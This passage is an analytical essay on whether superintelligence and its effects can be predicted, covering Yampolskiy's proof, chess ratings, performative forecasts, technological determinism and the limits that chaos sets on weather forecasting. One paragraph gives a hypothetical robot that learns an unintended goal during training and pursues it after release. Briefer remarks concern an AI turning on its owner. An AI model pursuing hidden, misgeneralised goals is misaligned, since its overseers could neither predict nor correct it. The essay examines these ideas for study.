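The same problem becomes harder after superintelligence arrives, because a machine smarter than the forecaster will then make the discoveries and decisions. Vinge wrote in a 1993 essay that science fiction writers were the first to notice this problem. He wrote that they felt "an opaque wall across the future" (quoted in Yampolskiy, 2019, *Unpredictability of AI*). They had once set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now found that careful extrapolation led to the unknowable much sooner.

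Yampolskiy also quotes a reply from the physicist Michael Nielsen, who calls it "ridiculous" to claim that people can make no useful predictions about a world with dominant AI. They can at least rule some things out, since the laws of physics will still apply. For example, no machine, however intelligent, should be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents.

This reply is strong where people understand a subject well and weaker elsewhere. People in the tenth century could not have listed what people in the twentieth would be able to do, even though they had the same kind of brain. People understand chemistry much better now than they did then, but the same is not true of psychology. Forecasters can therefore be more confident about which chemical reactions a superintelligence could not cause than about which arguments could not persuade someone.

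Bostrom replies with more ambitious predictions. He expects a superintelligence to spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several such machines competed, he thinks people should be able to predict some of their behaviour from economic theory. He also suggests that people could predict the later state of the world from the values of whoever creates the first superintelligence, because the machine would be powerful enough to make the world fit those values. This prediction holds only if the creators succeed in giving the machine the values they intend.

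### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy claims to prove that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter system, even if they know its final goals. He argues that a person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could also make those decisions, and so would be just as intelligent. This would contradict the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person.

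The weak step in Yampolskiy's proof is the inference that anyone who can predict the system's decisions must be equally intelligent. If a chess engine has no random element, a beginner can predict its every move by first running a copy with identical settings, without becoming a strong player. Yampolskiy could reply that the copy does the predicting and is as intelligent as the original. But the proof would then cover only people who work without such help, and developers can run copies of their systems. However, a copy shows them only what the system does in the situations they think to test, and a superintelligent copy might be dangerous to run.

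People can also predict a decision without being able to work it out themselves. A client who knows that an accountant is honest may know that the accountant will refuse to sign false accounts, even if the client could never have found the errors in them. The proof assumes that predicting a decision always means repeating the reasoning behind it.

A narrower version is more convincing. If intelligence means the ability to make good decisions, then nobody working unaided and at the same speed can predict every decision of a mind that makes better ones, because that person would then be able to make equally good decisions. This nearly restates the definition, and much can still be predicted. A beginner can often tell that a grandmaster will recapture a queen, and Yampolskiy says that his result does not rule out statistical predictions that are better than chance.

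A mind can also be unpredictable without being smarter than its observer. Two equally strong chess players cannot reliably predict each other's moves. Yampolskiy quotes a similar point about a machine that is less competent than people overall but still surprises them with its strategies, because it searches among options that people handle badly.

He also appeals to Rice's theorem, which shows that no method can decide, for every program, whether it will behave in some given non-trivial way. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find a related argument about AI safety too general. No method can decide for every program whether it behaves like a calculator, yet engineers make reliable calculators because they only have to understand the program they are building. This is less reassuring for AI, since developers do not understand large trained networks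 nearly as well as engineers understand a calculator.

A system's overall behaviour can also sometimes be predicted even when its details cannot. Yampolskiy cites work by the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld on cellular automata, simple grids in which each cell changes according to its neighbours. For some automata, the only known way to learn their exact future is to run them step by step. Israeli and Goldenfeld found simpler rules that reproduced the large-scale behaviour of some of these while ignoring the small-scale detail.

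### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs MIRI, apply the same idea to intelligent opponents in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book. They could not predict the moves of Stockfish 17, a leading chess engine, without playing chess at least as well as it does, but they could easily predict that it would beat them. They likewise expect that the smarter a machine acting in the real world is, the harder it is to predict its actions and the easier it is to predict that it will achieve its goals.

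Yampolskiy accepts much of this. He notes that Deep Blue's developers could not predict each move, only that it would try to win. He also suggests that an observer's surprise grows with the gap in intelligence. In chess, a wider gap does make the moves more surprising, but it makes the result less surprising.

Chess ratings make the second effect measurable. Under the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score, counting a draw as half a win, of:

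1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A player with no rating advantage should score 50 percent, one with a 100-point advantage 64 percent, and one with an 800-point advantage 99 percent. An observer who knows only the ratings can confidently predict the winner only in the last case. A confident prediction therefore requires one player to be much more skilled than the other, not just somewhat more skilled.

The example also shows that determinism does not imply predictability. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the rules of chess determine every possible game and its result, but that neither a person nor Stockfish can examine them all. When Stockfish surprises a human player with a move, the player learns a consequence of rules they already knew. Stockfish's past results are enough to predict that it will win, without calculating those consequences.

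No superintelligence has a record comparable to that of the chess engine Stockfish, so any prediction that it would have an advantage has to rest on argument. The contest must also leave room for skill. A child who has learned the right replies can force a draw at noughts and crosses against any opponent, and intelligence doesn't help in an honest game of roulette. Chess leaves an unusual amount of room for skill, and it gives both sides equal forces. If Stockfish starts with enough of its pieces missing, an ordinary player will beat it. A superintelligence might start with far fewer resources than the people who want to stop it, or with far more.

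The prediction also requires knowing the goal. In chess the rules supply one, and Stockfish's programmers built it to pursue that goal. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that outside games, finding out an AI's goal is itself a prediction problem. If its goal is just a summary of how it tends to behave, anyone who claims to know the goal is already claiming to know the behaviour. Writing the goal directly into the machine would largely solve the problem, but Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum regard this as a fantasy for the systems most likely to lead to AGI.

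The remaining possibility is that the machine acquires its goal during training. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a robot that learns to find a red square in a labyrinth. Its trainers suppose that its goal is to solve labyrinths. After they release it, it finds some red paint and begins to paint the ground, because it had actually learned to prefer red. Someone who watched the training would have correctly predicted the robot's success every time, but would have been wrong about what it did after its release.

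Yampolskiy quotes an answer to part of this objection, in which people find a huge alien machine and don't know its purpose. From its metal pipes and superconducting cables, they could still infer that intelligent designers built it to move materials and energy efficiently. Many different goals require energy, materials and knowledge, so an observer who didn't know a superintelligence's goal might still predict that it would seek these. This prediction assumes that the superintelligence pursues some goal consistently over a long period, which a trained system might not do. It also leaves out most of what people would want to know. A superintelligence that needs energy might buy it, build its own power stations or take it by force, and its choice could depend on the unknown goal.

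## Forecasts that change what people do

People who read a forecast of superintelligence can act on it by investing in AI companies, joining a laboratory or campaigning for a ban. The forecast can therefore help to bring about or prevent the event it describes, whereas predicting a comet's path does not change it. Some philosophers have argued that this influence of forecasts on events makes certain events unpredictable even in principle.

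### A device that does the opposite

*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. When someone feeds it a prediction of which light it will flash, it flashes the other one. An engineer could easily build such a box without using anything random. Yet nobody, not even Laplace's demon, could feed it a correct prediction.

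Ismael argues that the box is consistent with determinism. In a deterministic world the past fixes which light will flash, but that does not imply that a predictor inside the world could know the whole past and name the light. A future event depends on the complete state of the world, and however many facts a predictor collects, it can't be sure that nothing else exists that might interfere. Under relativity, what happens here a second from now depends partly on events so distant that no signal from them has reached us yet. The predictor's answer also helps determine which light flashes, so it would first have to predict its own prediction, and the box would then make that prediction wrong.

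Anyone who sees the prediction go into the box can predict the light perfectly, as long as their own prediction doesn't reach the box.

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, tried to prove a stronger claim by imagining a "contrapredictive", a person who wants above all to falsify predictions about their choices. A predictor may reveal a prediction without announcing it. For example, an insurer who refuses to cover a bad driver shows that it expects another crash, and the driver may take more care as a result. Someone who knows only that a prediction exists can choose at random among n options, which leaves the predictor one chance in n of being right. Someone who has all the predictor's information can do better by working out the prediction and doing something else. This works even if the predictor keeps the prediction secret, so Scriven concluded that the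 predictor cannot reach a true prediction by reasoning at all.

Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found that Scriven's proof tacitly assumes that the predictor and the person can both finish their calculations. The predictor has to calculate what the person will do, which includes the person's own calculations, while the person has to calculate what the predictor will conclude. How much computing each needs therefore depends on how much the other does. If only the predictor finishes, the prediction is correct, and if only the person finishes, the predictor has to guess. Lewis and Richardson see no reason to believe that both can finish. If they are right, people trying to defy predictions would pose little problem for a machine that could compute far more than they could, as long as it kept its predictions to itself.

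Calude and colleagues quote notes by the mathematician Rudy Rucker, according to which Gödel believed that a complete theory of human behaviour should be possible, but that a "mischievous person" who learned it could act so as to negate it. Gödel concluded that the theory exists but "no mischievous person will learn it". On Ismael's account, nothing has to keep the theory from mischievous people, because it can be true of them without giving them a correct prediction that they could read in time to defy it.

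Popper argued in 1950 that even in a world of classical physics, a predicting machine cannot answer every question about its own future. According to Takács, Popper derived this from Gödel's work. Popper also compared the machine to the hero of Laurence Sterne's novel Tristram Shandy, who writes his life story more slowly than he lives it. A machine that tried to record its own complete state would change that state with every entry. The argument rules out only a predictor that must predict its own future. The laws of nature could fix everything without such a predictor, so Takács goes too far in thinking the paradox shows that determinism contradicts itself.

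The most general result is in *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007), which proves that for every device that predicts, observes or remembers, there is at least one yes-or-no question that it cannot be guaranteed to answer correctly. Suppose that at noon a computer will display "yes" or "no" in answer to a question about the state of a deterministic universe at one o'clock. Let H be the set of all states the universe could be in at one o'clock if the computer displayed "yes" at noon. Now suppose the question is whether the universe will be outside H at one o'clock. If the computer displays "yes", the universe will be inside H, and if it displays "no", the universe will be outside H, so either answer is wrong.

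The result does not depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or a shortage of computing power, and it holds even if someone writes the right answer into the program. But the question is contrived, and Wolpert also proves that for any given question some possible device can answer it. The theorem therefore rules out a machine that can predict everything, but not one that can predict whatever its owner cares about. A follow-up, *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), proves that no two separate devices can each be sure of predicting the other, so two rival superintelligences could not both be infallible about each other. If one device could always match the other's answer, and the other could always contradict the first's, their answers would have to agree and disagree at once.

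### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

The economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so invalidate itself (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*). If the forecaster adjusted the forecast to allow for the reaction, people would react to the adjusted forecast, and so on without end.

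Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered him in a 1954 paper about prices, and Herbert Simon, a few years before his failed chess forecast, did so in a paper about election polls the same year. They showed that at least one forecast will be correct when published if the outcome responds continuously, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast makes only a small change in the outcome. Let p be the announced probability and R(p) the true chance once people have heard it. On a graph, R(p) is an unbroken curve from the left side of a square to the right, so it must meet the diagonal where R(p) = p, and the forecast at that point is correct.

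Suppose that announcing a probability p of superintelligence by some date alarms regulators, so that the true chance becomes 0.6 − 0.4p. The correct forecast satisfies:

p = 0.6 − 0.4p, so p = 0.6 ÷ 1.4 = 3/7, or about 43 percent.

If a forecaster announced 60 percent, the resulting alarm would cut the true chance to 36 percent, and the forecast would be wrong. A forecast of 43 percent would be right because it already accounts for the alarm it causes.

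The forecaster has to solve the equation before publishing. In *Reflexive Prediction*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) complained that the philosopher Roger Buck had misread their theorem as a claim about publishing wrong forecasts and correcting them until they converge. Such corrections may never converge. If publishing a forecast of p makes the true chance 1 − p, the correct forecast is 50 percent, but a forecaster who starts at 60 percent and publishes each correction will alternate between 60 and 40 percent indefinitely.

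The theorem fails if the response jumps. Suppose that the chance of superintelligence is 70 percent without a ban and 10 percent with one, and that a government imposes a ban after any forecast above 50 percent. A forecast of 50 percent or less leaves the chance at 70 percent, and a higher one lowers it to 10 percent, so no announced forecast can be correct.

The cosmologist John Barrow thought this kind of case defeated Simon's argument altogether. In a letter to a newspaper, Barrow (1998), in *In short*, objected that the theorem Simon used cannot apply to discrete choices. He was right about a single decision with a known trigger, but uncertainty about the decision can smooth out the jump. Suppose that the chance of a ban rises steadily from zero after a forecast of 40 percent to certainty after a forecast of 60 percent. Between those values:

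R(p) = 0.7 − 0.6 × (p − 0.4) ÷ 0.2 = 1.9 − 3p.

A forecast of 47.5 percent is then correct. Researchers disagree about how often people respond this smoothly. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites Richard Henshel's 1995 work for the view that the theorem rarely applies to real societies.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that forecasters can also cope with jumps by randomising. In the example with a sharp threshold, a forecaster could announce 50 percent about two-thirds of the time and 51 percent otherwise. Over many cases, the average forecast and the average outcome would both be about 50 percent. But the true chance would be 70 percent after one announcement and 10 percent after the other, so every forecast would be badly wrong. Perdomo warns that forecasts can pass this sort of test while explaining none of the variation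 in outcomes. Randomising is even less useful for a one-off event such as the arrival of superintelligence.

Even if a correct forecast exists, forecasters may not be able to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster must know how people would respond to every possible forecast, including how far they would believe it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecast uses a very narrow class of data. Nobody has measured how governments or investors respond to a published probability about AI.

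Several forecasts can also be correct at once. Suppose that any forecast below 30 percent keeps investors away, leaving a 10 percent chance of success, but any higher forecast attracts enough money to raise the chance to 60 percent. Forecasts of 10 percent and 60 percent would then both be correct. A forecaster concerned only with accuracy would have no reason to prefer either, although the choice may decide what happens.

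The Brier score, on which lower is better, gives the forecaster a bad reason to choose 10 percent over 60 percent. An accurate forecast of 10 percent scores 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 on average, while an accurate forecast of 60 percent scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the forecaster gets a better score by discouraging investors. The score can even reward a false forecast. In the example with alarmed regulators, the accurate forecast is 42.9 percent, but announcing 44.4 percent gets the best average score, even though it makes the true chance 42.2 percent. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) considers this problem for AI systems that make predictions. One remedy it discusses is to choose the prediction while treating the outcome as given, so that the system has no incentive to steer events towards outcomes that are easy to predict.

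### Targets, advertisements and warnings

Moore's law is the best-known technology forecast that helped bring about what it predicted. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for ten years. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years. From the 1990s until 2016, the semiconductor industry published roadmaps that set out how small and fast the parts of a chip should be in each future year, and which problems engineers had to solve first. Chipmakers and the companies that built the machines to print chips could then plan for the same dates. Moore came to call his law more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every company believed it would lose business if it fell behind the predicted pace.

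A target can make a forecast come true only while engineers can find a way to meet it. The 2001 roadmap projected that processors would run at more than 10 gigahertz by 2010. The industry wanted to meet that target as much as the others, but ordinary processors stayed below 4 gigahertz because faster ones overheated.

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" and described a sound bank that fails because its depositors believe it will. *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), by Borup, Brown, Konrad and van Lente, describes the same effect in research, where promises about a new technology attract money and allies, then become requirements. Once a funder has paid for a promised machine, the researchers have to try to deliver it, and rivals feel they must try too.

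Both pessimistic and optimistic forecasts have affected government funding for AI. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's research council that AI had not lived up to its promises and had poor prospects. Funding cuts followed, which slowed British research and made his pessimism look more justified. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, which promised computers that could reason and converse. The project missed its most ambitious goals, but Britain and the United States responded to it with large programmes of their own.

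Warnings can attract money as well. Yudkowsky has spent two decades arguing that superintelligence could kill everyone. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky had helped the AI company DeepMind get early funding and had played a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have exaggerated, but the mechanism is plausible, because anyone who warns that a machine could take over the world also implies that it would be extremely powerful.

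A company raising money for data centres and a campaigner seeking a pause both have a reason to publicise early dates for superintelligence. The dates may still be right, but agreement between the two groups is weaker evidence than it would be if one of them had a reason to publicise later dates.

Palacio-Vera's model helps to explain whether a forecast will be self-defeating or self-fulfilling. It contains "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a road they expect to be busy, and "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. Forecasts tend to be self-defeating among hermits and self-fulfilling among trackers. AI companies that spend more because they expect their rivals to do so are trackers. A government that steps in only because it expects companies not to restrain themselves is closer to a hermit. The same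 forecast of rapid progress can therefore lead companies to move faster and a government to step in.

Some forecasters hope to be wrong. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to limit these gases and later to phase them out, and the worst losses never happened. This shouldn't count as a failed forecast, but forecasters can't claim credit every time a predicted disaster fails to occur. Molina and Rowland have a good claim because governments acted and scientists then measured the gases declining. Von Foerster would have a much weaker claim for his population forecast, since most couples who had fewer children had never heard of his equation.

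Appeals for a pause in AI development have had less success so far. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but the leading companies did not pause.

### Whether technology follows a fixed path

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops along a path that human choice hardly alters. If it is true, forecasts could have little effect. This view is independent of determinism in physics. Competition could push societies towards the same inventions even if atoms behave randomly, and a treaty could still stop an invention in a fully deterministic world.

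Bostrom proposed a cautious version in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). His technological completion conjecture holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If superintelligence is possible, the conjecture implies that it will eventually arrive. But the conjecture gives no date and is consistent with a delay of three centuries, so it offers almost no support to a forecast of 2027 or even 2050.

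Simultaneous inventions are the main historical evidence that inventions are hard to avoid. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. If ten teams each have an independent 30 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 percent. Removing one team lowers it only to 96 percent.

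This shows that an invention seldom needs a particular inventor. It leaves open whether people could have stopped all ten teams, which is what a ban would try to do. The list is also one-sided, because it contains only things that somebody did invent or discover.

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe argues that people have a great deal of choice about technology in particular places and over short periods, but that military and economic competition narrows the choice on larger scales. A society that rejects a powerful technology may lose to one that adopts it, or may copy its rival to avoid losing, so the technology can spread even if nobody wants the overall result. Japan fits this account well. Its rulers restricted guns during more than two centuries of internal peace and near isolation, but the country armed itself with modern weapons within decades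 after American warships arrived in 1853.

People have also shown restraint in many cases. Katja Grace's *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022) lists technologies that people have slowed or avoided despite apparent benefits, including human cloning and some kinds of genetic engineering. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys by 2018, but nobody is known to have cloned a person. Human cloning is a weak test of Dafoe's account, though, because a country gains little power from it.

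In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Partly because of such fears, governments negotiated a treaty against their spread, and only nine countries have them today, although many more could build them. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons was less reliable, since the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a huge programme. Both treaties came after the weapons existed, whereas a ban on superintelligence would have to work before anyone built one.

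Superintelligence would offer enormous military and economic advantages, so competition should make it harder to restrain than cloning. But training the largest models takes huge data centres and chips that few companies can make, which are easier to monitor than a laboratory growing bacteria. Restraint also depends heavily on whether governments expect to be able to control a superintelligence. A country has no competitive reason to build a weapon that it expects to turn on its owner, but it has a strong one if it thinks that it could control its own and that only its rivals would fail to control theirs.

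### What the slowdown condition leaves out

The AI Futures Project forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher for 2027, barring a "substantial deliberate slowdown". This exception partly solves Morgenstern's problem, because the forecast would not be refuted if it frightened governments into a pause. But the forecast may still speed up what it predicts by attracting money and researchers, and it makes no exception for a deliberate speed-up.

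The condition also leaves readers to estimate the chance of a slowdown for themselves. Suppose that the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is 80 percent without a slowdown and 20 percent with one. Someone who gives a slowdown a 30 percent chance should expect:

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, or 62 percent.

Someone who gives a slowdown a 70 percent chance should put the chance that the machine arrives in 2027 at only 38 percent. Another forecaster who thinks a slowdown is less likely can accept the same conditional forecasts and still conclude that the machine will probably arrive that year.

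"If there is no slowdown" can also mean two different things. Suppose that fast and slow progress are equally likely, and that fast progress would provoke a slowdown 60 percent of the time and slow progress only 10 percent of the time. Among the cases in which no slowdown happens, progress is fast in:

0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 31 percent.

Yet if nobody were able to slow AI down, there would be a 50% chance of fast progress. The lower figure is right for someone who learns that no slowdown took place. The higher figure is right for a government that wants to know what will happen if nobody acts. A forecaster who writes "barring a slowdown" usually means the higher figure, but a market that cancels all bets if a slowdown occurs would tend to produce the lower one.

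A war that destroyed chip factories, or a financial crash that cut off investment, would slow AI, but not deliberately, so the forecast has to allow for such events. It is less clear whether one company delaying a model for safety tests, or one country restricting chip sales to another, would count as a substantial slowdown. Without a rule agreed in advance about what counts, forecasters could excuse almost any miss by pointing to some restriction that had held companies back.

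Estimating the chance of a slowdown means predicting what governments, companies and voters will do under pressure. Trends in computing power or task length are little help with this. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, for example, was much more accurate about technology than about politics.

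## Whether chaos and quantum randomness limit a superintelligence

If someone does build a superintelligence, its power may depend partly on how well it can predict the results of its actions. In January 2020 the computer scientist Mauro Vallati argued in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, that the nature of the universe might stop intelligence from growing without limit. In outline, he reasoned as follows:

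1. Solving a problem requires planning, and planning requires predicting what will happen.
2. Quantum theory and chaos make the universe unpredictable beyond a certain level of detail.
3. A growing intelligence would therefore reach a point where its predictions could not improve.
4. Its intelligence would then stop growing too, so there is no risk of a runaway AI.

Vallati also suggested that the universe may only look random because people are not intelligent enough to understand it. Einstein suspected that quantum theory is incomplete and that hidden variables determine what looks like chance. If he was right, Vallati wrote, a superintelligence might discover those variables and predict everything. Vallati did not decide whether the randomness is real or only apparent, and he advised caution.

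The first step is broadly right, although some intellectual work hardly involves predicting the physical world. Neither chaos nor quantum randomness makes a mathematical proof harder to find. The second and third steps are true of only some systems. The fourth step is the weakest. A superintelligence has to greatly exceed people, but it doesn't have to keep improving forever, so a limit on prediction matters little if it is far above what people can do.

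Heninger and Johnson (2023) make a more careful version of the argument in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. They claim that chaos limits performance on certain tasks so much that even unlimited intelligence would not do them well, but they accept that many other tasks leave ample room to exceed human ability. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how much chaos limits performance on each task.

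### How errors grow

Chaos makes errors grow exponentially, so after time t an initial error δ₀ becomes roughly:

δ(t) = δ₀ · e^(λt),

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast errors grow. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size Δ. Solving for the time at which this happens gives the prediction limit:

T = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ₀).

Because of the logarithm, each tenfold improvement in measurement adds the same amount of time to the prediction limit, about 2.3/λ. If a forecaster's measurement error is a thousandth of the error that would ruin the forecast, doubling the prediction limit requires reducing the measurement error to a millionth of the ruinous error, and doubling the limit again requires reducing it to a trillionth.

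Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, applies this to a simplified pinball table. Three disks of radius R = 2 centimetres stand L = 5 centimetres apart. The ball moves without friction, and the player tries to keep it bouncing between the disks.

Imagine two possible paths for the ball, parallel and a tiny distance d apart. They meet the curved edge of a disk at slightly different points, where the surface faces in directions that differ by an angle of at least d/R. The bounce doubles that angle. By the time the ball reaches the next disk, the paths are at least this far apart:

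L × 2d/R = 5 × 2d ÷ 2 = 5d.

An error therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If it starts at the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, then after 12 bounces it is:

5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m ≈ 0.024 m, or 2.4 cm.

This is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody could predict whether the ball would hit the next disk. A measurement a million times finer would extend the prediction by only log₅(10⁶), or about 8.6, bounces.

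Heninger's view that quantum mechanics rules out better than atomic precision, even in principle, is too strict for something as heavy as a pinball. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how precisely an object can have both a position and a momentum, but for an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, it would allow an error of only about 10⁻¹⁷ metres. The forecast could then last about 22 bounces, if not for heat, which makes the atoms in the ball and disks vibrate by much more than this error. Still, making the precision ten million times finer adds only ten bounces, which supports Heninger's main point.

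The computer scientist Curry Guinn ran similar calculations. Guinn (2020), in *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, argues that the main purpose of intelligence is to predict the future, and that superintelligent machines may therefore be only slightly more capable than people. His simplest example squares a number, subtracts 1.9, and repeats:

xₜ = xₜ₋₁² − 1.9.

With a starting value of 0.5, an error of 10⁻¹⁰ (atomic precision) ruined the forecast after 49 steps. When Guinn made the error a million times smaller, the forecast lasted 74 steps. It lasted only about 154 steps even when he reduced the error to the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, which he treats as the smallest measurable distance. For three bodies pulling on each other by gravity, the same improvement from atomic to Planck precision extended the forecast from 1,865 seconds to 10,394.

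These results are sound, but they cover only one way to improve a forecast: measuring the starting point more precisely when the equations are already known. Many human forecasts fail because people have the wrong equations, too little data or too little time to calculate, and a superintelligence might do better on all of these. The practical effect of chaos also depends on how fast errors grow. The orbits of the inner planets are chaotic too, but an error takes around ten million years to grow tenfold, so chaos has a negligible effect on planning a flight to Mars.

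### Chess and neural networks

Guinn also argued that extra computing power would bring only modest gains even without chaos, because the number of possible futures multiplies with every step ahead. He had the chess engine Stockfish play itself to produce 100 different positions. He then had it choose a move in each, limiting how many future positions it could examine, and compared its choices with the three best moves from a search of 2³⁴ positions (about 17 billion), which took around four hours. Beyond about 2¹⁹ positions, each doubling of the search changed Stockfish's choice only about 5 percent of the time.

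Small improvements like these can add up to a large advantage. Guinn himself estimates that a player who finds a better move 5 percent of the time, and never a worse one, will win 60 to 70 percent of games. Under the Elo system, a 60 percent score corresponds to a lead of about 70 points. If ten successive doublings each gave that lead, the total would be 700 points, enough for an expected score of 98 percent. (The best engines gain less in practice, because most games between them are draws.)

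The comparison also used Stockfish's own evaluations as the standard, so it could not reveal positions that Stockfish evaluates wrongly however long it searches. Later in 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. They reported that the new version won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against the old one. This improvement came from better evaluation and did not require an exponentially larger search.

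Guinn also expected neural networks to level off. He pointed out that a network typically stops improving after enough training, and that adding layers can eventually make it worse. This is often true when the network's size or its training data stay fixed. Since then, developers have increased network size, data and computing power together. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI reported that the prediction error of language models fell by roughly a tenth for every tenfold increase in computing.

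Guinn predicted this kind of diminishing return, but the systems still became much more capable. Over the next six years, language models went from writing passable paragraphs to solving famous open problems in mathematics. A modest gain in predicting the next word can apparently require, or come with, a large gain in ability. Of the assumptions in Guinn's argument, the least accurate has been that ability rises only as fast as predictive accuracy.

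### The two-week weather limit

Weather is the chaotic system people have tried hardest to predict. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the usual two-week limit on forecasts to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and his colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. If errors always doubled at the same rate, better measurements could keep extending the forecast, though at increasing expense.

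In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz described a stricter limit. Small swirls of air change faster than large ones, so errors about small swirls also grow faster, and then spread to larger patterns. Suppose that errors in patterns 500 kilometres across take five days to ruin the forecast for patterns twice that size. Suppose also that each halving of the size cuts the time by 37 percent, as a standard theory of turbulence implies. Even if the initial error is confined to infinitely small swirls, it will ruin the large-scale forecast after:

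5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = 5 ÷ (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days.

No improvement in measurement could extend the forecast beyond that limit. Many meteorologists reserve the term "butterfly effect" for this kind of limit, because ordinary chaos does not produce it.

In a presentation at ECMWF, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, the meteorologist George Craig put the limit of weather prediction at 13 days and the range of the centre's own forecasts at about 7. A perfect model would add one or two days, and better knowledge of the starting conditions another four or five. Reaching the limit would require cutting the errors in those conditions to about a tenth of their present size. On these figures, a superintelligence could almost double the range of weather forecasts but could not extend it past 13 days.

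Vonich and Hakim have challenged the limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. For 732 starting times in 2020, they repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions until GraphCast's forecast matched the weather that followed as closely as possible. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary errors in weather data, but they reduced the ten-day forecast error by 86 percent on average. In a longer experiment with 61 starting times, the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days. Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may affect large-scale weather only weakly.

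However, they could find these starting conditions only because they already knew the weather of the following weeks. If the atmosphere is deterministic and the model is perfect, the true starting conditions will give a perfect forecast at any range. But a forecaster has to find them without knowing the later weather, and Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that nobody can yet do this in real time.

Their results may also have a less surprising explanation. When they fitted the starting conditions to 14 days of weather, errors after the 14th day grew as they do in an ordinary forecast, and the advantage disappeared near day 30. This is roughly what would happen if the fitting kept the forecast close to the real weather for two weeks and an ordinary forecast began from there. Some of the adjustments also compensated for GraphCast's own faults. The adjusted starting conditions reduced GraphCast's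 error at four days by 62 percent, but reduced the error of another AI model, Pangu-Weather, by only 21 percent.

AI weather models are also a poor test of whether the limit exists, because they seem to leave out the process that causes it. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, started six AI models from conditions that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. In some models, these differences did not grow rapidly at first. In others they did, but the growth came from numerical noise, which in some cases disappeared when the same model ran on a different type of processor. In a conventional physics-based model, the differences grew as expected and reached the largest weather patterns after about two weeks.

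Newer models designed to produce a range of possible forecasts have a similar weakness. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) tested four of them in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* and found that errors spread to larger scales, but the models poorly reproduced the fast initial growth of the smallest errors.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that this weakness helps explain why AI forecasts are so good. The training data leave out small, fast motions, so the models learn the average effect of those motions without their rapidly growing errors. They tested the idea on one of Lorenz's toy models of the atmosphere, with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. An AI trained on all the variables at the shortest time step reproduced the rapid error growth, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times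 worse than those of an AI trained only on the slow variables at longer intervals.

They found the same pattern in Pangu-Weather, whose forecasts were useful for 9.3 days when it ran in 24-hour steps but only 2.0 days when it ran in one-hour steps. The Pangu-Weather result is weaker evidence, because taking more steps also gives a model more chances to add its own errors.

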